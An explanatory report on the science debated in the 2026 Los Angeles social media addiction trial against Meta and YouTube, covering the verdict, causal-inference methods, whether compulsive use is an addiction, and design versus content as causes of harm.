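# The adolescent mental health science behind the 2026 social media addiction verdict

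## The lawsuit, the verdict and the terms of the dispute

On 25 March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Instagram's owner, Meta, and Google's YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a 20-year-old woman who had used both platforms since childhood. The jurors decided that each company had been negligent in designing or running its platform and had failed to warn users of the danger. They awarded her $6 million. Thousands of similar suits were pending, and hers was the first to go to trial. Both sides drew on research about compulsive use, adolescent development and the causes of teenage depression, and scientists disagree about much of it.

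### What the jury decided

The woman appears in court papers as K.G.M., and her lawyers called her Kaley in front of the jury. She brought two claims, negligence and negligent failure to warn, which the court divided into seven questions for each company. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), jurors first decided whether Meta was negligent in the design or operation of Instagram, and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M. A "substantial factor", California's test for legal cause, must contribute more than trivially to the harm but need not be the only cause.

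The other five questions concerned warnings. Jurors had to decide whether Meta knew, or should have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to a minor who used it in a foreseeable way, and that users would not realise the danger. They also had to decide whether Meta failed to warn adequately, whether a reasonable company would have warned, and whether the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in Kaley's harm. The case on that last question rested partly on testimony from her mother, who said before trial that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known of the harms. The jurors answered yes seven times for Meta and seven times on the same court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). Neither form mentions addiction or names an illness.

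The jury was not unanimous, but California required only nine of the 12 jurors to agree, as Huamani and Ortutay (2026) explain in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, and the same two jurors dissented throughout. Schulze and Leib (2026), in *Jury decides YouTube, Meta should pay $6 million in damages*, report a vote of ten to two on every question about negligence and warnings. The Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026) reports a closer vote, nine to three, on the size of the damages and how to divide them.

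Half of the $6 million compensates Kaley for her harm, and the other $3 million is punitive. Before the jury could consider punitive damages, the *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* required it to find, by clear and convincing evidence, that a company had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. The jurors found that both companies had. They assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube and split the punitive award the same way, so Meta's total share is $4.2 million and YouTube's is $1.8 million. The trial judge later refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies had appealed by mid-July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

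Press accounts put the trial's length at anywhere from a month to seven weeks, mostly because they count different things. Opening statements began on Monday 9 February, as PBS News reported that day in *Landmark trial accusing tech giants of harming children with addictive social media* (2026). The jury got the case on 13 March, after a little under five weeks of argument and testimony. It deliberated for more than 40 hours and returned its verdict on the ninth day of deliberations, in the trial's seventh week.

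### Kaley and the other plaintiffs

Kaley comes from Chico, in northern California, and filed her suit as a teenager. She began using YouTube at 6. Reports disagree about how old she was when she started using Instagram. Huamani and Ortutay give her age as 9, Schulze and Leib as 10, and Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), an NPR report, as 11. All three ages are below 13, Instagram's minimum age for an account.

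She alleged that heavy use had disrupted her emotional development and contributed to anxiety, depression and thoughts of suicide, according to the Daily Journal's *Google tells jurors plaintiff not addicted to YouTube in bellwether trial*. She also described body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. She told jurors that addiction to the two platforms led to her depression, according to the ABA Journal's *Plaintiff testifies about addiction in trial against social media companies* (2026). In earlier testimony, which Judge Carolyn B. Kuhl quoted in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), she made the weaker claim that social media had "contributed to" her anxiety and depression. The weaker claim is enough in law if the contribution was substantial.

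In her suit, she blamed design features, the parts of a platform that the company itself builds, such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. She could not base the suit on third-party content, the posts and videos that users make, because a federal law known as Section 230 largely shields platforms from liability for it.

She originally also sued TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat. Snap settled on 20 January, according to the Daily Journal's *Snap settles social media addiction litigation ahead of trial* (2026). TikTok reached an agreement in principle on 27 January, hours before jury selection began, as Bloomberg's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026) reported that day. Schulze and Leib place both settlements in February, which conflicts with these reports from the time. The companies disclosed no terms, so the settlements don't show how strong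 the evidence against them was.

A $6 million award is minor for companies of this size, but the case mattered because it was a bellwether trial, a test case that a court tries early so that both sides can see how a jury responds to their arguments. Fortune's *Google lawyer on YouTube* (2026) notes that Kaley was one of three plaintiffs selected for such trials. In January Bloomberg counted about 2,500 personal injury cases, more than 1,000 suits by school districts and about three dozen by state attorneys general. Some of these, including Kaley's, belong to a coordinated proceeding before Judge Kuhl in Los Angeles, and others to a parallel proceeding in federal court. One day before Kaley's verdict, a New Mexico jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta in a case separate from both proceedings, under that state's consumer protection law.

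Much of the litigation has since ended in settlement. In August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to resolve the claims of 47 states, as PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported. The second Los Angeles bellwether did not get past jury selection. Meta settled with K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, according to *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026). Within days Snap had settled with her and a 16-year-old co-plaintiff, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported that the trial was over. As of early November 2026, Kaley's was the only Los Angeles case in which a jury had heard the science and reached a verdict.

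### How researchers look for causes

Kaley's lawyers had to prove a claim about one young woman, but most of the research they could draw on describes groups. The simplest design is the cross-sectional study, in which researchers measure social media use and mental health at a single time. Suppose a school asks every pupil, on one morning, how late they went to bed and how gloomy they feel. If the late sleepers are gloomier, the school has found an association, but it can't tell from the answers which came first. In a longitudinal study, researchers measure the same people repeatedly. The school could ask the same pupils both questions every autumn for five years, then check whether late nights in one year go with a gloomier mood the next, among pupils who started out equally cheerful.

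The order of events matters because of reverse causation. People who take painkillers report more headaches than people who do not, mainly because the headache came first. Likewise, a teenager may scroll for hours because she is already miserable. Meta told Kaley's jury that her struggles began before she used social media, an argument consistent with that explanation.

Confounding is harder to deal with. Children with bigger feet read better because they are older. Conflict at home might similarly drive a teenager to her phone and make her depressed, so that phone use and depression rise together even if neither affects the other. Kaley's home life was central to the defence. *Meta, Google Pivot in Addiction Trial to Accuser's History* (Mekelburg and Spoto, 2026) describes a Meta lawyer playing jurors a recording of Kaley's mother screaming at her. Researchers can adjust for a confounder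 if they have measured it. Following people for years does not remove the problem, because conflict at home can come before both the phone use and the depression.

An experiment avoids this problem by taking the choice away from the participants. The school could toss a coin for each pupil and have those who get heads hand in their phones at nine every evening. With enough pupils, chance spreads unhappy homes and anxious temperaments about evenly between the two groups, so a later difference in mood probably comes from the phones. But the pupils know which group they are in, and their expectations may affect what they report. Drug trials avoid this with a dummy pill, but social media has no equivalent. Kara Bagot, a child psychiatrist and one of the plaintiffs' experts, said in pretrial testimony that because researchers cannot easily blind anyone to social media use, they turn to cross-sectional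 studies and look for results that hold up when others repeat them. Repetition protects against flukes but much less against a confounder, since every study that fails to measure it can repeat the same mistake.

Researchers measure depression with many different questionnaires, so they compare the sizes of effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread. By convention, an effect of 0.2 SD is small. Men's heights have an SD of roughly 7 centimetres, so a gap of 0.2 SD between the average heights of two groups of men would be about a centimetre and a half, which is hard to notice by eye. If depression scores in two groups follow bell curves 0.2 SD apart, a random member of the worse-off group will score worse than a random member of the other about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

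The same 0.2 SD gap looks bigger among the people who are most unwell. If 10% of the healthier group met a clinical cut-off, about 14% of the other group would, and in the United States that difference would amount to a lot of teenagers. The average also doesn't show whether everyone got slightly worse or one person in ten got worse by 2 SD while nobody else changed. The second possibility matters more for a plaintiff who claims serious injury.

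### General and specific causation

The law distinguishes general causation from specific causation, as Judge Kuhl explained on 22 September 2025 in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), her ruling on which of the plaintiffs' experts could testify. An expert on general causation, she wrote, offers evidence that something is "capable of causing a given type of harm", whether across the whole population or only within a subset of people, and need not say that it is the only possible cause. Specific causation is whether it harmed a particular plaintiff. Judging that requires knowledge of the plaintiff's exposure and of the other possible causes, and Kuhl left it to specific causation experts and the jury.

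Kuhl explained the jury's role with the example of an employee whose company wrongly fires her and who then becomes too depressed to leave the house for six months. The company may point out that she was also going through a divorce. Jurors often have to decide how much of someone's distress the defendant's conduct caused and how much came from the rest of life, and Kuhl saw Kaley's kind of case as no different in principle.

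Her phrase about a subset matters because a study can find almost no average effect across all teenagers while a vulnerable minority suffers badly, and general causation would still hold for that minority. But general causation doesn't establish that social media harmed a particular person. In the cut-off example, if social media caused the whole gap, ten of every 14 heavy users over the line would have been there anyway. Without facts about her own life, we would have to guess that a depressed young woman who was a heavy user was probably one of the ten.

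ByteDance, TikTok's owner, argued before it settled the case that Kaley already had mental health problems when she started using TikTok. Kuhl answered in her November 2025 order that jurors would still have to decide whether Kaley's later use contributed to those problems or increased them.

The case therefore raised three scientific questions: whether social media addiction exists, whether platforms can cause mental harm in young people, and whether they harmed Kaley.

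The dispute over addiction is partly about words. The term "social media addiction", used strictly, implies that some people's use amounts to an addictive disorder. Neither DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, nor ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, lists social media addiction as a diagnosis. "Problematic social media use" is a looser and less contested term for use that a person struggles to control and that disrupts sleep, school, relationships or mood. Researchers measure it with questionnaires. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told the jury that problematic use was real but different from clinical addiction, whereas Bagot uses the two terms for equivalent disorders. YouTube's lawyer denied that either term fitted Kaley. He told jurors that she had averaged 29 minutes a day on YouTube over the past five years (Claims Journal, *YouTube Lawyer Sees No Addiction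 From Half Hour of Videos*, 2026) and that neither her father nor her therapist considered her an addict.

The companies maintained throughout that there is no scientific proof that platforms can cause harm. The plaintiffs' experts said the evidence as a whole was strong enough to show that they can. Because of Section 230, the experts also had to tie the harm to the platforms' design and not merely to what young people saw on the screen.

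Meta pointed to Kaley's turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her troubles. Her lawyers only had to persuade nine jurors that the companies' negligence had played a substantial part in her harm, even if there were other causes.

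## Whether compulsive social media use is an addiction

YouTube's lawyer cited Kaley's average of 29 minutes a day on the site as a sign that she was not addicted to it. The figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because time measures only how heavily someone uses a platform. *When time slows down* (2025), a paper on social network addiction, points out that two people can spend equally long online and only one of them have a problem. A pupil who spends three hours a day running her school's Instagram page, but stops easily in exam week, is a heavy user. Her classmate may have a problem with only half an hour a day, if she spends it online at two every morning after promising herself she would sleep.

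Large surveys now count intense use and problematic use separately. In *A focus on adolescent social media use and gaming*, a 2024 report for the World Health Organization's European office, Boniel-Nissim, Marino and colleagues classed 32% of adolescents as intense users, who are in near-constant contact with other people online, and another 11% as problematic users. Intense users do well in some respects, such as support from friends, though this varies by country. Problematic users tend to have lower mental and social well-being.

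A habit is something a person does so often in the same setting that they barely have to decide to do it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), psychologist Esther Rincón of San Pablo CEU University gives the example of looking at social media in bed every night. She sees no problem with this unless missing a night makes the person restless or irritable, because the habit has then become a need.

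Anna Lembke, a Stanford professor of addiction medicine who testified for the plaintiffs, defines compulsion as a preoccupation with using something despite a conscious desire to abstain. She defines addiction as compulsive use that continues despite the harm it does. She also calls addiction a chronic, relapsing brain disease, which is a further claim about the behaviour's underlying cause.

### What the diagnostic manuals list

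DSM-5, which the American Psychiatric Association published in 2013, places gambling disorder in the same chapter as alcohol and opioid disorders. Gambling disorder was the first condition in that chapter that doesn't involve a drug. The association put internet gaming disorder, with nine proposed criteria, in an appendix of conditions that need more study.

The World Health Organization went further on games, making gaming disorder a full diagnosis in ICD-11. The diagnosis requires that a person has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and continues despite harm. Neither manual has an entry for social media, so some researchers have borrowed the gaming criteria. *ICD-11-Based Assessment of Social Media Use Disorder in Adolescents* (Paschke, Austermann and Thomasius, 2021) adapted a gaming questionnaire and tested it on 931 German adolescents, each with a parent.

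Boer, Stevens and colleagues (2021) argue in *Validation of the Social Media Disorder Scale in Adolescents* that the omission of social media addiction from diagnostic manuals is partly an accident of timing. Social media use took off with smartphones around 2012, when work on DSM-5 was well advanced, and manuals usually take decades to recognise a new disorder. That is a reasonable explanation for DSM-5 but a weaker one for ICD-11, which governments adopted in 2019. By then teenagers had been using Instagram for years, and the WHO could have listed social media alongside gaming.

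The American Psychiatric Association has also been less reserved outside its manual. In a report that appears in the Los Angeles Superior Court's September 2025 ruling on the experts, Dimitri Christakis, a paediatrician and another of the plaintiffs' experts, quoted the association describing social media addiction as problematic and compulsive use that often disrupts people's functioning and relationships. In the same passage, he cited the association's more cautious view that excessive use has the potential to develop into a behavioural addiction. An association needs less evidence to describe a problem to the public than to add a diagnosis, so neither the description nor the lack of a diagnosis in the manual settles whether compulsive use is an addiction.

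### Lembke's criteria and the nine-question scale

Lembke tests for addiction using a shorthand she calls the "4 Cs". Control refers to using more than intended or being unable to cut back. Compulsion is the unwanted preoccupation described above, and craving is a physical or mental state of wanting. Consequences are problems that the use causes but that don't stop it, including things the person leaves undone. Lembke adds tolerance, which is needing more to get the same effect, and withdrawal, which is distress when going without. A patient doesn't have to show all six.

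The signs she uses condense DSM-5's 11 criteria for substance use disorders. The companies complained that she was using her own shorthand, but they did not explain where it differed from the manual.

Lembke also cited the Social Media Disorder Scale, a questionnaire with nine yes-or-no questions about the past year that takes about 45 seconds to complete. In *The Social Media Disorder Scale*, van den Eijnden, Lemmens and Valkenburg (2016) assumed that social media disorder and internet gaming disorder are both forms of internet addiction, so they adopted the nine DSM-5 criteria for gaming disorder. They wrote three questions for each criterion, tested all 27 on Dutch adolescents and kept the best-performing question for each. They also adopted the DSM-5 cut-off, which classifies anyone who answers yes to five or more questions as a disordered user.

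Nora is an invented 15-year-old who uses Instagram and YouTube every day. The table shows her answers beside those of the 6,626 Dutch pupils studied by Boer and colleagues. The researchers split the sample in two, and each percentage is the average of the figures for the two halves.

| Criterion | Question, in brief | Nora's answer | Dutch pupils answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation | Regularly unable to think about anything except getting back to social media? | Yes. She spends most last lessons waiting for her phone. | 26% |
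| Tolerance | Regularly dissatisfied because you wanted more time on it? | No. She thinks she spends too long already. | 8% |
| Withdrawal | Often felt bad when you couldn't use it? | Yes. She is low and snappy whenever she has no signal. | 18% |
| Persistence | Tried to cut down and failed? | Yes. She has deleted Instagram twice and reinstalled it within days. | 25% |
| Displacement | Regularly uninterested in hobbies because you preferred social media? | Yes. She has given up the guitar. | 14% |
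| Problem | Regularly argued with others about your use? | No. Her friends are on their phones as much as she is. | 16% |
| Deception | Regularly lied to parents or friends about your time on it? | No. Nobody asks. | 12% |
| Escape | Often used it to avoid thinking about unpleasant things? | Yes. She scrolls when she is worried about school. | 29% |
| Conflict | Serious conflict with parents or siblings over your use? | No. Her parents work late and haven't noticed. | 5% |

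Nora's score of five meets the 2016 cut-off for the disorder but not the later one. Boer and colleagues used a statistical method that groups people with similar answers, and found three groups. About 62% of pupils were in a group that answered yes to almost no questions, 35% were in one that mostly answered yes to two to five, and 3.6% were in one that mostly answered yes to six or more. They therefore set the cut-off for problematic use at six, which puts Nora in the middle group, which they call risky.

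Nora's score also depends on other people. If her parents came home earlier and began to object, she might argue with them, lie about her hours and have one really bad row. Her score would then rise to eight, even though her scrolling hadn't changed. Three of the nine questions, those on problems, conflict and deception, work this way. Šablatúrová, Rečka and Blinka (2022), in *Validation of the Social Media Disorder Scale using network analysis*, tested the scale on 13,377 Czech adolescents and found that answers to these three were more closely correlated than a single underlying trait would explain. One trait still dominated the answers overall, so adding up the yeses is reasonable. But a teenager with watchful parents and one with absent parents can get different totals for the same behaviour.

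The scores are not very stable either. When 238 of the Dutch adolescents in the original research retook the test after two months, their two scores correlated at 0.50, where 1 would mean everyone kept their place in the ranking. Scores also correlated at only 0.20 to 0.25 with how often the adolescents used social media each day, which is one more reason not to read much into Kaley's 29 minutes.

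Lembke told the court that the scale was a valid, scientifically accepted way to diagnose social media addiction, although she does not use it in her own clinic. She pointed to a much larger study, *Cross-national validation of the social media disorder scale* (Boer, van den Eijnden and colleagues, 2021), which covered 222,532 adolescents in 44 countries. It concludes only that the scale appears suitable for measuring and comparing problematic use, and it avoids the word "addiction". In the Dutch study, Boer and colleagues wrote that researchers would need clinical samples to find out whether the scale works as a diagnostic tool. The original paper's accuracy figures for each question show only how well a single answer matches the result of the whole scale. None of these studies compared the scale's results with the judgment of a clinician who had examined the teenager.

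### The argument that the condition is real

The case for calling compulsive social media use a disorder is that behaviours can be addictive, that some users show the same pattern as people addicted to substances, and that this pattern impairs them. On this view, the condition is real whether or not a diagnostic manual lists it.

The claim that a behaviour can be addictive is hard to reject outright, because DSM-5 classifies gambling as an addiction and ICD-11 also classifies gaming as one. The companies tried to show that Lembke herself had once limited addiction to substances, quoting her testimony in opioid lawsuits in 2021 and 2022. Judge Kuhl found that they had mischaracterised it. Those lawsuits concerned only drugs, and Lembke's 2021 book *Dopamine Nation* already dealt with digital media.

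A better objection is that gambling shows only that behavioural addictions exist, so each other proposed addiction needs its own evidence. *Beyond time spent online* (2026), a paper on addiction-like symptoms, notes that researchers were discussing television addiction as a disorder by 1991, and that hypersexuality and exercise have since been proposed as behavioural addictions. Critics say that the criteria vary between proposals and that there is little evidence about what causes these conditions or how they develop. They also object to applying signs of drug dependence to everyday activities.

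The evidence that some users resemble people with substance addictions comes from clinicians and from questionnaires. Lembke, who treats drug and alcohol patients, says the patterns of behaviour are "highly recognizable" to someone who does that work. Her experience counts for something, though other people can't easily check it. The questionnaires are easier to check but prove less, because their designers turned addiction criteria into questions and were bound to find some teenagers who answered yes. Nora's bad mood without a signal and an opioid patient's withdrawal may be different states even though both come under the same heading.

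The three groups in the Dutch results differed in how many symptoms their members reported, and no particular combination of symptoms set the problematic users apart. Compulsive use therefore looks more like a continuous scale from mild to severe than a separate illness that some people have and others lack. It could still be a disorder. Doctors treat high blood pressure even though there is no natural gap between high and normal, and they choose a threshold based on where the danger rises. To choose one for social media use, they would need to know what happens to people above and below it.

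Problematic use is at least strongly associated with impairment. After adjusting for sex, age, education and ethnic background, Boer and colleagues estimated that 40% of problematic users had emotional problems in the borderline or abnormal range, compared with 11% of pupils in the lowest group. For poor sleep quality, the figures were 46% and 15%. The middle group fell in between on both measures, so a teenager like Nora is also more likely to have these problems than one in the lowest group.

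But this was a cross-sectional study, and the paper acknowledges that pupils may turn to social media to cope with troubles they already have. The survey questions may also produce part of the link. A teenager who worries a lot has more unpleasant thoughts to avoid, so she is more likely to report using social media to escape, and a family that argues about most things will argue about phones too. Rincón reports that patients rarely come to a clinic saying they are addicted to Instagram, and usually have digital problems alongside something else, such as anxiety, depression or a substance addiction. This fits Lembke's opinion that addiction to social media can harm young people's mental health, particularly if they have another psychiatric disorder. It also fits the sceptic's view that the other disorder is mostly responsible for the patient's problems.

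People who accept the same evidence can still disagree about whether compulsive social media use is a real addiction, because "real" can mean two things. It can mean that some young people want to stop, can't, and suffer for it. The evidence for this is good, and clinicians on both sides of the argument about the label describe such patients. "Real" can also mean a distinct disorder with its own causes and course, for which the evidence is thin. Compulsive use may instead be a symptom of another problem, so a clinician who finds it still has to look for the cause.

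The plaintiffs needed only the weaker meaning of addiction for their case. Kuhl ruled that the companies could be liable if their design was a substantial factor in making plaintiffs addicted or in getting them to use social media in another harmful way.

### The runner, the novels and the pimple-popping videos

The companies' sharpest criticism was that Lembke's criteria would classify almost any absorbing pastime as an illness. They told the court she had conceded this in her deposition, the sworn questioning before trial, where the examples included Victorian novels, outtakes from *American Idol* and videos of people popping pimples. The ruling includes enough of the testimony to check their claim.

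A lawyer asked Lembke whether he would be addicted to running if he ran three miles every other day for months, missed a Wednesday because of work, and was irritable as a result. She said she would not make that diagnosis because he had described no compulsive or out-of-control use and no harmful consequences. The lawyer replied that irritability can itself be a harmful consequence. Lembke agreed, but said that it was not enough for a diagnosis. She would look for several symptoms together, and would want to know how severe and pervasive the irritability was.

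Her answer holds up, because the runner has mild withdrawal and perhaps some craving, but nothing else on her list. If he ran on a stress fracture, hid it from his wife and had tried and failed three times to stop, the criteria would begin to fit, and it would be reasonable to say he had a problem.

Lembke had reservations about whether someone could be addicted to Victorian novels, and said only that it was "possible". Kuhl added that Lembke had not studied the matter and was being invited to speculate. The companies had presented Lembke's answer as a concession.

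The companies did the same with the pimple-popping videos. Asked whether someone could become addicted to them, Lembke said that people can become addicted to watching videos on a platform designed to be addictive, and that the content is less important. She said a certain kind of video typically draws people in, but the medium soon matters more, and they end up watching things they never planned to see. Kuhl accused the companies of misrepresenting this testimony, and she was right, based on the transcript.

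Still, Lembke's reply about the videos doesn't fully answer the objection. Her six criteria describe a person's behaviour and don't refer to the product, so someone who met them all by reading Trollope would qualify just as a YouTube viewer would. Lembke believes that the design of platforms leads many more people to meet the criteria than novels do, but the criteria can't establish that causal claim.

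The objection that the criteria are too broad is stronger against the questionnaire. If its nine questions asked about novels instead of social media, a happy, bookish 14-year-old could answer yes to five: she can't think of anything except getting back to her book, wishes she had more time to read, feels bad when she has to leave her book at home, has lost interest in hockey, and reads to forget about school. Five is enough for a disorder under the 2016 cut-off, though not under the later threshold of six, yet she has never tried to stop reading and has come to no harm. In a consultation, Lembke would ask how bad each symptom was and would not diagnose her with a disorder. The yes-or-no questionnaire doesn't measure severity, so the objection counts for more against survey estimates than against a careful diagnosis of one person.

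### The dopamine account

Lembke also offered an explanation of how addiction takes hold. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that brain cells use in responding to rewards. In her account, a rewarding drug or behaviour temporarily increases dopamine activity in the brain's reward pathway. The brain adjusts by producing less dopamine and reducing the number of receptors that respond to it, a process called neuroadaptation. With repeated use, some vulnerable people develop a lasting dopamine deficit, so that it takes more to give them pleasure and less to cause them pain. They then use the substance, or repeat the behaviour, mainly to escape the misery of being without it.

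This account is appealing because it explains several symptoms together. The raised threshold for pleasure explains tolerance, and the deficit explains withdrawal. Lembke argues that social media can start the process because it offers more social rewards than ordinary life does and makes them easier to get, more novel and unpredictable. Nora, for example, never knows whether she will find forty likes or none when she next checks her phone.

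The companies objected that Lembke had neither carried out nor cited a study that measured how much dopamine people release while using social media. In the ruling, Kuhl treated such a study as non-existent. Lembke replied that no brain scan or blood test can diagnose any addiction, and that doctors recognise addiction from patterns of behaviour, the same patterns they see in people addicted to drugs and alcohol. She otherwise relied on what researchers know about dopamine in general, and reasoned by analogy.

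Her reply is correct about diagnosis. Doctors treat alcoholics without measuring their dopamine, and it would be odd to require that measurement for compulsive Instagram use. But the companies were questioning the mechanism, and her reply doesn't make up for the missing measurement. If doctors identify addiction from behaviour alone, the dopamine account is an explanation of the condition, not further evidence that a particular teenager has it.

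The first step in Lembke's account, dopamine release, is the least informative, because a good meal also involves dopamine and most people don't become addicted to meals. Addictive rewards must differ from ordinary ones in the later steps, adaptation and a lasting deficit, and Lembke's argument that social media causes these depends on an analogy with drugs. Another plaintiffs' expert cited brain-imaging studies in which likes activated reward regions, but such scans track blood flow, not dopamine release. The account may well be right for some heavy users. Kuhl found the analogy reliable enough for a jury to hear, which is a much lower standard than showing that it is true.

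### How many people are affected

Estimates of problematic social media use vary so widely that a percentage means little without the questionnaire and cut-off behind it. Two Dutch studies show this best because they used nearly the same nine questions. Van den Eijnden and colleagues recruited adolescents through a market research company in 2014 and 2015, required at least five yes answers, and found rates of 7.3%, 11.6% and 10.3% in three samples. Boer and colleagues surveyed pupils in schools in 2017 and put 3.6% in the problematic group. The second study's stricter threshold and different way of finding participants are much likelier explanations for the lower rate than the problem shrinking by more than half in under three years.

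The 44-country study by Boer and colleagues, which fixed the threshold at six, found problematic use in 7.6% of adolescents in 2017 and 2018, with national rates from 3.2% in the Netherlands to 16.4% in Malta. *A cross-sectional study on social media addiction* reports that 18.3% of 720 students aged 18 to 25 in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh met the cut-off on a different instrument, the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, which covers the six core signs of addiction. The country, ages and questions all differ from those in the European surveys, so the comparison can't show whether problematic use is more common among Indian students.

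In the best-known estimate, 11% of adolescents had problematic social media use in 2022, up from 7% in 2018. It comes from Health Behaviour in School-aged Children, a WHO-backed survey that covered almost 280,000 young people aged 11, 13 and 15 in its 2022 round. The rate was 13% among girls and 9% among boys, and Boniel-Nissim and colleagues found that problematic use was most common among 13-year-olds. The survey is repeated with similar samples, so the rise is more informative than the level. However, the pandemic fell between the two rounds, and teenagers may also have become more willing to describe their use as a problem.

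When a condition is uncommon, even a questionnaire with a low error rate can flag more people without it than with it. If 2% of teenagers had an addiction, and a questionnaire correctly classified 95% of teenagers with it and 95% of those without it, it would flag almost 7% of all teenagers, and fewer than three in ten of those flagged would be addicted. These numbers are hypothetical, and the real ones would have to come from the clinical comparison that the scale still lacks.

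Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American adults who used Instagram and compared their symptoms with whether they thought they were addicted. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, reports that 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, and 5% agreed substantially. Only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood concluded that most excessive use is habit. They suspect that the press has encouraged people to mistake habit for addiction. They found 4,383 American news articles from a three-year period with the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 with "social media habit".

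Natalia Martín-María, a psychologist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that treatment for addiction may not help people who merely have a strong habit. They might do better to turn off notifications, keep the phone out of sight or switch the screen to grey. A habit may still be harmful, and the platform may have helped form it, since notifications are cues that trigger habits.

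In a second study, with 824 adult Instagram users, Anderson and Wood had one group think about their use as an addiction before answering questions. Those participants felt less in control than the others and blamed both themselves and the platform more. This is a reason to be careful about using the word "addiction" with teenagers, and possibly about relying on surveys, since someone who has learned to think of herself as addicted may be quicker to say that she tried to cut down and failed.

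It is unclear how far these findings apply to adolescents. Participants in the first study were 44 years old on average, and the 2% figure represents only about eight of the 380 people. Martín-María called for the study to be repeated with people aged 12 to 30. Saying that users "overestimate" their addiction also assumes that the symptom checklist is right, despite the weaknesses described above. Dutch teenagers seem to have had some insight into their own use. In the first sample that van den Eijnden and colleagues tested, teenagers' ratings of how addicted they felt correlated with their scores on the nine-question checklist at 0.48, nearly as strongly as those scores correlated with their scores two months later.

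## Whether harm from platform design can be separated from harm from content

To win her case, Kaley had to prove more than that she was addicted to Instagram and YouTube. Under Section 230, a girl who develops an eating disorder after months of watching strangers' dieting videos on Instagram can't recover damages from the company for carrying them. Kaley's lawyers therefore had to trace her harm to the companies' own design, even though other people had posted almost everything she saw.

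### Design and content as joint causes

Meta argued before trial that infinite scroll had only led Kaley to watch content, so any harm must have come from the content. Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court rejected this argument in a November 2025 order. She wrote that a company can still be liable for the harm a feature itself did, even if the feature drove someone to keep watching harmful posts.

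Meta was relying on a "but-for" test, under which something is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. With no posts, Kaley would have had nothing to watch, so posts were a but-for cause of whatever happened to her. But most injuries have several such causes. Suppose a landlord never repairs the light on a staircase, a neighbour leaves a box on the steps, and a tenant trips over it in the dark. She would not have been hurt if the box had not been there or if she could have seen it. The landlord can't escape liability just because the box was also a cause.

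Kuhl reasoned similarly in the Los Angeles Superior Court's September 2025 ruling on the experts. She ruled that Section 230 protects a platform's decisions about whether to publish or remove users' posts, but not negligent design that was a substantial factor in a plaintiff's harm, even when the harm also required a user's post. She conceded that jurors might struggle to exclude harm from content when setting damages, but said juries draw similar distinctions in other cases.

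The jury's instructions followed this rule. Calvert (2026), in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*, quotes them as barring liability for "recommending any third-party content" to Kaley or for allowing it to appear. Jurors could hold the companies liable only for harm from the platforms' design or operation. Calvert also writes that the jury found that content was not what harmed her, but this overstates the verdict. The Los Angeles Superior Court's verdict form for YouTube had seven questions, which covered "design or operation" but not whether content had also harmed her.

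Kuhl described the evidence in stronger terms in June 2026, when she refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", according to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes a similar passage about YouTube. Kuhl was deciding whether the jury had enough evidence for its verdict, not what she would have concluded herself. Even so, this is a bigger claim than her rule needed. Under that rule, a feature that did damage only when it delivered certain kinds of post would still be a legal cause of harm, even though the harm depended on the content.

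### How each feature might cause harm

Most of the proposed mechanisms have two steps. A feature makes people use the platform more, or makes it harder to stop, and the extra use then harms them, for example by reducing their sleep.

The companies put up less resistance to the first step, the claim that platform design encourages excessive use. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer who later advised Instagram's wellbeing team, was ready to testify that infinite scroll, likes and notifications have this effect, based partly on Meta's own data about how many notifications children receive and how long they spend on the platform. The companies did not ask Judge Kuhl to exclude that opinion. She barred him from testifying as an expert that social media causes mental illness, because he had no training in the subject.

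Infinite scroll loads more posts whenever a user nears the bottom of the page. The last page of a newspaper and the "next" button on older websites gave readers a moment to decide whether to continue. Gary Goldfield, one of the plaintiffs' experts, wrote in his report that an infinite feed has no such stopping cues. Autoplay also starts the next video automatically, so viewers keep watching unless they act to stop.

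Kaley testified that infinite scroll had harmed her and that YouTube's autoplay had contributed to her addiction. Her testimony is evidence about her own experience, but she couldn't compare it with a childhood in which she had to press a button for each video. Researchers could make that comparison between groups by giving two randomly assigned groups the same videos in the same order, with autoplay on for only one of them. They would see within days whether autoplay lengthened viewing, but would need much longer to find out whether it made anyone depressed.

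People usually explain the pull of notifications by the unpredictable rewards that Lembke described, which also keep people playing slot machines. Goldfield cited a 2023 study by Maza and colleagues, in which young people who frequently checked their accounts went on to show more activity in the brain's reward regions while they waited for social feedback. Those who did not check habitually showed the opposite pattern. But the study examined checking habits that participants already had, so it can't show that notifications created them. Frequent checkers also showed more activity in a region involved in self-control, and it isn't obvious whether that is a bad sign.

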